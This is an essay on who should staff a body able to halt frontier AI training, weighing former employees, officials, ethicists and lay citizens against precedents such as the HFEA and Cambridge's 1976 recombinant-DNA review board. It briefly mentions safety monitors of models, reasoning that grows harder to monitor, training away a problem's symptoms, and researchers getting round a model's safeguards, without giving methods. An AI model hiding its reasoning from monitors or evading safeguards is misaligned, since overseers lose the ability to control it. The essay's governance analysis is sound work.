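The best evidence against this worry is that many former staff have publicly attacked their old employers. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". On 8 September 2026, the day before Christiano's appointment, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital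 Market Reports wrote that month that he had called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI had replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed.

These people show that former staff can be independent, but not that most are, since resignations in protest get more news coverage than departures on good terms. Protest can also make former staff look biased against the company. Korbak and colleagues would be well qualified to examine OpenAI's safety cases, but the company could fairly object to being judged by people it had just fired.

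A body could bar members from cases about their former employer, whether they left on good or bad terms. If it oversees several developers, it would lose fairly little expertise this way, because someone who worked at Anthropic knows a lot about how OpenAI probably trains its models. A committee that oversees only OpenAI could not use former OpenAI staff at all and would have to recruit from rival companies, which have their own reasons to want OpenAI's work halted.

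Former staff may be bound by confidentiality agreements, which protect a company's secrets, or by non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when it is true and uses no confidential information. TechCentral reported that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a policy that could cancel former employees' equity if they spoke out against the company. A member still bound by a non-disparagement agreement could not sign a public decision that called their former employer's safety case misleading.

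A company can release members from such an agreement, or a law can make it unenforceable for anything they tell the body or publish on its behalf. Confidentiality is less of an obstacle if the body can demand documents, because the former employee only needs to know which ones to ask for and doesn't have to reveal what they contain. Asking whether the monitors were running reveals no secrets, though asking for the records of a particular unpublished experiment might.

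People may still fear speaking out even after a waiver. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal left former colleagues "afraid to speak". By their account, they had followed OpenAI's rules on working with outside safety groups, but the company was still developing those rules while they investigated the Hugging Face attack. People who saw this happen may be cautious about what they tell a halting body, even one with the legal right to hear it.

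Former staff may also hope to go back. Jasmine Wang, the letter's third author, was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK government's AI safety institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, joined the company in July 2026. A member who wants a job like theirs has a reason to avoid angering developers. Banning members from working for developers for some years after they leave the body would help. But a young machine-learning professor who has never worked at OpenAI may want such a job even more than former staff do.

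The last objection is that inside knowledge goes out of date quickly. Christiano left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT, and before it had a thousand agents to keep track of. But knowing what to ask stays useful for longer. Whether a developer has fixed a problem or only trained away its symptoms was worth asking in 2021 and still is. Christiano has also spent time since then testing newer models for the government. More detailed knowledge, such as why the latest model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, may be out of date within months. The people who have it left recently or still work at the company, and they are also likely to have the most shares, the closest friends there and the best chance of returning.

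### Voting member, adviser or staff

How much these objections matter depends on the job. The objections about shares, loyalties and hopes of returning apply in full to a voting member, because any of these could change the vote. The objection about non-disparagement agreements also applies in full, since members may have to defend a halt in public. Dated knowledge matters least for this role, because members mainly contribute judgement and can get current facts from others. A seat therefore suits someone who left a company some years ago and has kept up with the field.

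An adviser answers members' questions but has no vote. If members know about the adviser's shares and friendships, they can discount the advice or ask someone else, although they need some technical skill to notice when an answer is slanted. Confidentiality is the biggest obstacle, because advisers are useful only for what they are free to disclose. Outdated knowledge is easy to avoid, because the body can choose someone who left a company recently for each case.

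The secretariat is the full-time staff who question the company, collect evidence and write the papers that members read before voting. A staff member who leaves a worrying result out of a summary can affect the outcome as much as a vote would, and nobody may notice. Rules on shares and loyalties should therefore be nearly as strict for staff as for members. The hope of returning to an AI company is probably strongest among staff, since many would be in mid-career. Short contracts would keep their knowledge up to date but send them back to the job market sooner. One partial remedy is to hire from several companies and have two people from different companies check each important summary.

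OpenAI's committee seems to have no secretariat. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

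Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. The committee could borrow OpenAI employees this way, but they would still depend on the company for their pay and careers. Hiring a few former employees of several developers to work only for the committee would probably improve its oversight more than adding a second former employee as a voting member.

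## The case for government officials

OpenAI's committee can hold back a model because OpenAI agreed to let it. A body that oversees several developers will eventually have to stop one that hasn't agreed to its authority. That means forcing a private company to leave computers idle, perhaps at a cost of billions of dollars, and democracies normally reserve such coercion for the state, acting under a law. Government officials are also easier to hold accountable than professors on an independent panel. If a commerce secretary wrongly halts a training run, Congress can summon the secretary, a judge can suspend the order, and voters can turn against the president who made the appointment.

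Officials can also see evidence that outsiders can't. How much a country loses by pausing depends partly on how far behind a rival country is. The best estimate of that gap, and any evidence that foreign spies have already copied the model, may be classified. Officials can enforce a decision too, because a government can fine a company, take it to court or cut off its supply of chips, while an independent panel that a company ignores can only criticize it publicly.

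A government must enforce a halt order, but its officials don't have to decide when to issue one. Bailiffs and prison officers carry out the verdicts of juries they don't sit on. Similarly, intelligence agencies can brief members from outside government who hold security clearances. Accountability is officials' best claim to a vote because it is harder to delegate. That claim is weaker when the reasons for a halt are secret, since voters can't punish a bad decision if they never learn why officials made it.

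### Who would hold the power under current proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether to halt AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the bill in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would leave the decision to a judge. Under their draft Great American AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would license private auditors to check frontier developers. Each violation would cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* explains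 that if an auditor found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The two representatives introduced the core of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Judges are used to hearing both sides, and a president can't fire them. But somebody has to bring the case first, and the attorneys general who would bring it are politicians or political appointees. A court that can block only deployment would also act too late to stop a training run.

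Dario Amodei's proposals shifted from mostly voluntary steps to legislation over the autumn. In September, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted governments to make other companies match Anthropic on evaluator access, and to help where the law gets in the way of companies slowing down together. As he summarised them, none of the three steps gave anyone the power to halt a training run.

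The November essay went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A much stronger model would have to wait before it could help build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.
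- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Amodei wants testing to come with a government power to block releases, internal use and training if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He asks for "a well-defined administrative process", so that nobody makes "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But his proposal for this power mentions only "the government", without naming an agency or saying who would staff it. The power could therefore go to a cabinet secretary, a panel of engineers or a general. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A developer might then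 face several bodies able to stop it.

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sketches a more specific institution, a federal agency with a chair and about five members. He prefers a group to a single head because it deliberates more and brings in more points of view. The agency could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably subject to court review. In some cases it might have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and State and the White House budget director.

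Sunstein calls the sketch "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative", and he is unsure whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it. In principle he would make it independent of the president, but he doubts that Congress can still do so after the Supreme Court's recent ruling on dismissals. He doesn't say what qualifications the five members should have. Emergency orders could presumably apply to a training run, but he doesn't mention training, and a company would surely challenge such an order in court.

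None of this is close to becoming law. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that although Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, a bill would still have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

### What the White House has set up

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force*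 (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser.

The task force coordinates federal policy, consults companies and the public, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Several members have power in their own jobs, but the mandate doesn't let the group stop a model. Nearly all of those named are political appointees, and none is there as an AI safety specialist.

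The companies' own promises come from an accord that their executives signed at the White House a few days earlier. Under it, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and the three leading developers are to hire outside auditors by the end of December and form internal safety teams. The accord is voluntary, and each company still decides whether to stop its own work. The Associated Press described the accord as a way for the industry to police itself.

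| Body or proposal | Who would decide | What they could stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Secretary | Foreigners' access to a model | Used in June 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nobody | Nothing | Began in October 2026 |
| Safety teams and auditors under the accord | The company | Only what the company agrees to stop | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Bill |
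| Great American AI Act | A judge, if an attorney general asks | Releases | Draft, partly introduced as a bill |
| Amodei's proposed law | "The government" | Releases, internal use and training | Essay |
| Sunstein's commission | About five commissioners | Imminent or catastrophic threats | Sketch |

Only export controls have stopped anything so far, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export.

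### Should company leaders set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, answered Amodei's September essay within days. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that became inconvenient.

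Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and backs the requirement with big fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

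By November the two men were closer than Karpf's title suggests. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one reckless company is enough to endanger everyone. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are some evidence that a company leader will slow down without being ordered to. But according to Parekh, Amodei called them experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them whenever it likes, as Karpf warned.

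The usual reply to Karpf is that officials would be worse. A government that thinks it is racing China may refuse to halt anything, or an administration may halt its critics' models and spare its allies'. Rivalry with China is a weaker reason to prefer company leaders than it seems, because they worry about it too. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Political favouritism is a more serious objection, since only a government can punish a company by shutting down its product.

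### What officials did in 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May. Under the draft, developers could have chosen to show the government their strongest models up to 90 days before release, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency would have designed classified tests (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand because he feared the order could weaken America's lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Sacks had phoned him that morning to argue that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing and let China take the lead, according to Lawfare.

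So rivalry with China was enough to stop even a voluntary review, at least for a while. Trump signed another order on 2 June that ruled out any mandatory licensing of models. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how that happened. Security researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and about 24 hours later Lutnick issued the order, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing that no law gave Lutnick this power.

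The order undermines the claim that officials will never stop an American model while China is competing, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so fairly. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government used its models, and Michael, now on the Super Intelligence Force, had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his argument doesn't depend on it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of Trump, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

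Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, so the restriction on its model counts against the idea that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. The comparison is rough, though, because OpenAI got a request and some warning, while Anthropic got an order on a Friday afternoon.

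Officials who decide in secret lose much of the accountability that justifies giving them the power. The administration reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but still hadn't published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use such a system to give one party's campaign early access to a model, or to demand changes to what a model will say before allowing its release. It doesn't report that either has happened, but secrecy would make both hard to detect.

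Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture. He argues that because no agency could check Amazon's claim, one company's word was enough to shut down another company's product, and that this is the kind of industry capture critics of a regulator fear. People who want officials kept out draw the opposite lesson from the episode.

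All these government interventions concerned who could use a finished model. The decisions to pause or postpone training in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing the two is unfair to officials, because no law written for AI let them stop a training run. Nobody has yet seen how American officials would use such a power.

### Civil servants, appointees and intelligence officials

"Government official" covers people with very different incentives. A career civil servant who has tested frontier models for several years can compare this year's safety case with last year's, and normally stays when a new president arrives. Civil servants from the testing centre are therefore the officials most like the technical experts considered earlier. Karpf's point about pay applies to them too, since a good tester could earn several times as much at a developer.

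Civil servants are also easier to bring under political control than their job security suggests. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. They would answer to two of the president's appointees, the science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An administration that can change whom testers report to, and whether they publish, can control them without firing them. In *AI doesn't need regulator, it needs referee*, an article from his office, Representative Sam Liccardo has called for "fire walls on political influence" at the centre.

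A political appointee answers more directly to elected leaders and can get other departments to act, which took Lutnick about a day. But an appointee owes the job to one person, may know little about AI, and usually leaves within a few years, before some consequences of a bad decision appear. These qualities are reasonable in someone who signs an order and defends it before Congress, but less suitable in someone who must tell a president that the evidence is too weak.

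Intelligence and military officials know the most about foreign programmes and attempts to steal models, and they are used to handling secrets. But their departments also want to use the models. The Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over the use of its models, and OpenAI has a contract to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. If Michael sat on a halting body, he would have to stay out of any case about Anthropic, and probably any about OpenAI, its main competitor. A retired officer with a current clearance would have fewer such ties.

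If the body had room for only one official, a career civil servant with experience testing models would probably be the best choice, as long as the White House couldn't reassign that person during a case. Intelligence agencies could brief the members without voting. Hastings-Woodhouse divides the work similarly, with an expert board that rules on safety and a separate geopolitics division that tracks rivals' progress.

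### Letting a president halt but not restart

A law could also split the decision, so that a president alone could order a halt but a board would have to approve resumption. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is similar in that either the project's leaders or its staff can start an emergency pause, but only the board can end it. Her plan does not, however, give a president the power to start a pause or apply that power to private companies.

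The split would keep the speed that officials showed in June. It would also give the president less leverage over the company. A president who can lift a halt can ask for something in return, such as a friendlier chatbot or a better price on a government contract. The company has less reason to offer such favors if only a board can lift the halt.

But it doesn't help if the president doesn't want a halt. Trump dropped a voluntary testing scheme to protect the country's lead, so he would very likely not have stopped a training run over an ambiguous result. The board or the staff who run the tests would also need the power to start a halt.

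The rule also makes a vindictive halt last longer. On a five-member board that needs two thirds to approve resumption, two members loyal to the president could keep a company's model offline indefinitely. The Center for American Progress proposes making any presidential power to restrict models temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A halt might lapse after 30 days, for example, unless a majority of the board renewed it. But then a dangerous project would restart if the board deadlocked.

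The default could depend on what the president has stopped. Shutting down a model already in use hurts its users at once, as cyber-defenders using Mythos 5 found, so such a halt should lapse unless the board renews it. Stopping a training run mainly causes delay, because the developer can save the half-trained model and resume later. It makes more sense for that halt to continue until the board is satisfied, unless the delay would let a more reckless rival take the lead.

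## The case for ethicists and members of the public

A board that decides whether a stopped training run may resume has to judge both how much danger there is and how much is tolerable. People often propose adding ethicists and members of the public to help with the second judgment, and usually mention them together. Ethicists would be included because they reason well about values, and members of the public because they bear the risk and so should have a say in it. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other, because skill in moral reasoning doesn't give a person the right to risk other people's lives, and people don't gain that skill by being in danger.

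### What an ethicist could add

Suppose a month's pause would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model kills everyone, but would also mean that cures preventing half of all deaths arrive a month later. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lead to roughly 2.5 million deaths. Going ahead would lead to 8 million deaths on average, a thousandth of the world's population, so pausing looks better. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to 800,000, and going ahead looks better.

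A board could do this arithmetic without an ethicist, but it might then assume that the result settles whether the risk is acceptable. An ethicist would ask what the calculation leaves out. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a further loss and how large it is. It's also unclear whether averages are the right guide to a gamble that humanity can lose only once. Depending on the answers, a 1 in 10,000 risk could be reasonable or indefensible.

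Ethicists can also find the moral claims in a technical document, such as a developer's statement that the remaining risk is "acceptable." A board makes a moral claim too when it halts one company's model in March and allows another's in June at the same estimated risk, and somebody should make it explain the difference.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known outside body that applies values to a technology company's decisions. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional law professor who sits on it, told Lawfare that its 20 members are experts in some area of social media regulation. They test Meta's decisions about posts against the company's own standards and international human rights law. The board's decisions are binding, as Schuett notes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, but its broader policy recommendations are not. Meta had responded to 326 of these recommendations by December 2025,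 according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), though a response can be a refusal.

Several members of the Oversight Board think AI companies should learn from it. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want an AI equivalent to have funding the company can't take back, staggered fixed terms, dismissal only for cause, members from around the world and published reasons. Another member, Nossel (2026), also drew on the board's experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what AI oversight would require.

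Most of the safeguards Yoshino and Lemos list would protect members of any profession from the company, so they give less support for including ethicists in particular. Meta's Oversight Board applies written standards such as human rights treaties, but no such treaty sets a tolerable probability of extinction. Meta can also restore a wrongly deleted post a month later, whereas extinction is irreversible.

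The main problem with giving an ethicist a vote is that the choice of ethicist may decide how the vote goes. An ethicist who thinks preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else will vote differently from one who gives priority to people who are ill now, and both may reason without error. There is no record of past successes to show which of them is right, so people will argue over appointments on the basis of the candidates' views.

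In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council on the ethics of AI, and dissolved it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigration. Another appointee had already withdrawn. The council would only have given advice, and people would presumably fight harder over seats on a body that could halt a model.

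An ethicist would probably do more good as an adviser or on the secretariat than as a voting member. For each case, they could write down the value judgements that the decision depends on and how the answer changes with each. Members could then disagree openly about whether, say, future generations count. Giving an ethicist a vote requires the stronger belief that their conclusions are better than other people's, not just clearer.

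### The claim of people who bear the risk

A member of the public doesn't need any such skill. If a training run ends in catastrophe, most of the people it harms will own no shares in the company and will never have worked there. In medicine, knowing more doesn't by itself give someone the right to decide. A surgeon knows far more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who remark that "a yes only counts if a no was possible", include patient consent among fifty older safeguards they think AI governance could learn from.

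Elected governments are supposed to represent the public, but people vote for a president on many issues at once and can't judge decisions that officials make in secret. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 62 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures don't show that people would prefer a panel of citizens.

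Lay members can see the evidence in each case, ask questions that specialists have stopped asking, and tell the public if the process was a sham. That makes them worth including, but two or three lay members can't consent on behalf of eight billion people.

British law requires a lay majority on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research and can refuse or withdraw a licence. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be someone who is or has ever been a doctor, has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or has helped to commission or fund research on them. People from those groups must make up at least a third, but fewer than half, of the other members. A twelve-person authority must therefore have four members from those groups and eight lay members, including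 the chair and deputy chair.

The authority still operates under that Act, according to HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026). HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting 24 January 2018* (2018) record six lay members, one of them a bishop, and four professionals. An AI body with the same rule would have to include several people who had trained or funded a frontier model, but none of them could be its chair.

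American law requires much less of institutional review boards, which decide whether research on human subjects may go ahead, usually at a university or hospital. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members, including at least one mainly concerned with non-scientific matters and at least one with no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. The same person can meet both requirements, so a five-member board may have just one lay outsider. A board can bring in specialists for a difficult case, but they can't vote. At a full meeting, the board can't approve a study unless a non-scientist is present.

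HHS's *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* points out that two federal agencies define "non-scientist" differently in their guidance, even though their rules use almost identical wording. A halting body would have the same problem defining "lay", since a bank regulator is a layperson about neural networks but hardly an ordinary member of the public.

### Who gets the outside seats on AI bodies

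Recent plans for AI bodies mostly fill their outside seats with people like the bank regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a body of five to seven members, with five seats specified:

- AI safety research
- public health, or another field with mature ways of holding people to account
- institutional investment
- law or supervision
- an industry that uses AI

No company or fund under review would get a seat on the body, and a pooled fund would pay for its work. The body would read AI companies' answers to questions such as who can stop a system, and publish a verdict on each answer. An adequate answer would name a person, a date and a number. It would also describe a stop that someone had used or tested, or admit that nobody had done either. The body would publish its first verdicts within eight weeks of the deadline for answers.

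This body could not halt anything. But Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a later stage would need a short emergency stop that "only the independent body can extend". The power to extend a stop would make the independent body part of a halting body, and its membership would matter much more.

Four of the five named seats go to people from outside AI research, a larger share than the British rule requires. None is for an ethicist or someone without a relevant career. This mix seems sensible for judging whether a company's chain of command is real, but it gives people who bear the risk little say. The member from institutional investment might also come from an industry that loses money when AI companies stop work.

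California has also preferred accomplished people. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom named four experts to advise on his executive order on AI. The state is considering whether to make companies accept independent verifiers and build a "kill switch" for frontier models. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists them:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer
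- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute

Of the group's four members, Reich, a political philosopher, comes closest to being an ethicist. All four have spent years around technology policy. The group can only advise, and if the state requires a kill switch, somebody will still have to decide who can use it.

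### Nine residents of Cambridge

The best precedent for ordinary people judging halted research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory in 1976 for work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The laboratory would have had P3 containment, the second highest of four levels. Scientists disagreed publicly about whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill. Residents picketed city hall with signs that read "No Recombination Without Representation", according to Cambridge Day.

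On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on it.

In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan rejected proposals for a panel of scientists because it would be very hard to find any who knew the subject but had no "preconceived views" on it. He also rejected proposals for a panel of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. His objection to a panel of scientists applies almost unchanged to AI, where a government choosing between specialists who put the danger at 2 per cent and those who put it at 98 per cent more or less decides the verdict.

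Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the nine people Sullivan appointed. They were the city's health commissioner, a businessman and former mayor, a former councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a policy programme at Tufts University. None had done research in biology, but they were hardly a cross-section of the city, since two were doctors and two had sat on the council.

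According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), the health commissioner began as chair but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members, with former mayor Daniel Hayes as chair.

The members learned the science by reading and asking questions. Sullivan gave them the new safety guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and papers from both sides. They could ask to see laboratory plans and reports from Harvard's and MIT's safety committees, and could hire scientific consultants with his approval. They heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, famous scientists and laboratory technicians. They spent another 25 hours in discussion, according to the National Academies' *Agriculture and the Undergraduate*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how they thought of themselves as a citizens' court and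 wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

In January 1977 they recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. The most important extra rule required researchers to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council adopted the recommendations unanimously. It also set up a permanent committee to oversee the work, and P4 experiments stayed illegal in the city.

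People on both sides accepted the result. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it, told Dalton in *DNA, Eventually* that the board had impressed them. Meselson, however, thought the rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments.

With hindsight, he was probably right that the board was too cautious. According to Cambridge Day, there has been no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA anywhere since. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote "We need to be cloning now" and complained that the city had banned work that the NIH allowed.

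The caution had the unplanned benefit of making Cambridge more attractive to at least one company. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to nearby cities with no rules, because there "the battle […] has been fought". A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried next door in Somerville, where 200 residents turned out and the city refused a permit. Scheffler argues that strict but settled local rules helped the industry to grow. The universities and Boston's hospitals also drew companies, so nobody can say how much the rules contributed. Still, this is some evidence that letting the public decide can make a permission last.

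### Do lay members just believe the experts?

The Cambridge board demanded stricter rules than the voluntary guidelines, even though Harvard and NIH scientists had assured its members that the guidelines were more than adequate. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many claims of safety had rested on analogy and theory instead of hard data. He was praising a board he had sat on, in a magazine whose publisher had campaigned against the laboratory, but the stricter rules themselves are on record.

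The members didn't invent those rules, however, so they were choosing between experts more than out-thinking them. Hayes told Dalton that the rules came from other groups' reports, and that the one about weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study.

That is still useful, but only if there are experts to choose between. Park and Thacher give much of the credit to a minority of local scientists who opposed the research and came to testify. A body reviewing an unreleased model might hear only from the company that built it. Its lay members would then have no other account to compare with the company's, however good their questions.

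In a 1996 mock jury experiment, the psychologist Joel Cooper and two colleagues showed people a civil trial with a scientific witness. People found the witness more persuasive if he had impressive credentials when his testimony was complex, but credentials made little difference when it was simple. Safety cases are complex, so lay members may well defer to the most distinguished witness when they vote.

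A body could reduce this by paying an independent specialist, with full access to the model, to argue against each safety case. It could also require developers to write a version that non-specialists can follow, though a plain summary can also hide a weakness. The number of lay members matters too, because one non-scientist on a board of five can ask awkward questions but can't win a vote alone, while the HFEA's lay majority can outvote the professionals. Even a lay majority would add nothing to the professionals' judgement if it always followed them.

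### Do they take too long?

Sullivan gave the Cambridge board two months, but it took more than four, and the council extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. No frontier developer would want to leave a half-trained model idle for that long while lay members learned what a neural network is.

But most of that time passed between meetings. The hearings and discussions took about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work, and part of that was an introduction to the subject, which permanent members would need only once. With training in advance and a few days free for each case, they might reach a decision in a week or two.

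That is still too slow for an emergency, but staff or officials could order the first stop, and lay members would then only need to vote on what happens next. In Cambridge, similarly, the council had already stopped the research, so the board only had to decide whether and how it should restart.

### Choosing members by lot

Sullivan picked people he considered suitable, so his board was only as neutral as he was. A government could use a lottery instead, as it does for juries. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households and ask who is willing to serve. They then draw the final group from the volunteers so that it matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. No politician or company can pack a body chosen this way. But volunteers differ from people who ignore the letter, perhaps especially in how much they worry about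 AI, and matching on those traits doesn't fix that.

Citizens' juries have worked for narrower questions about AI. In 2019 British health researchers and the country's data protection regulator ran two five-day juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 members each. The jurors chose between more accurate AI systems whose decisions couldn't be explained and less accurate ones whose decisions could. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

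The 36 jurors, who had no special knowledge, made a distinction that a blanket rule in favour of explainable AI would have missed. Their task was easier than deciding whether to halt AI development, because they didn't have to judge which expert was telling the truth about a dangerous model, and nobody lost billions of dollars because of their answer.

An article in Just Security proposes "user councils" as one of several checks on AI companies, alongside oversight boards and academic laboratories. But users are the wrong group to draw on for a body that can halt development, because a catastrophe would also kill people who have never used a chatbot, and heavy users have more to lose from a halt than most people.

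A lottery is a poor way to fill only one or two seats. Suppose 30 per cent of the public hold some view about AI risk. Three people drawn at random would include nobody with that view about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). With twelve people, this would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. A body that wants its lay members to reflect the public therefore needs a group closer in size to a jury than to one or two people.

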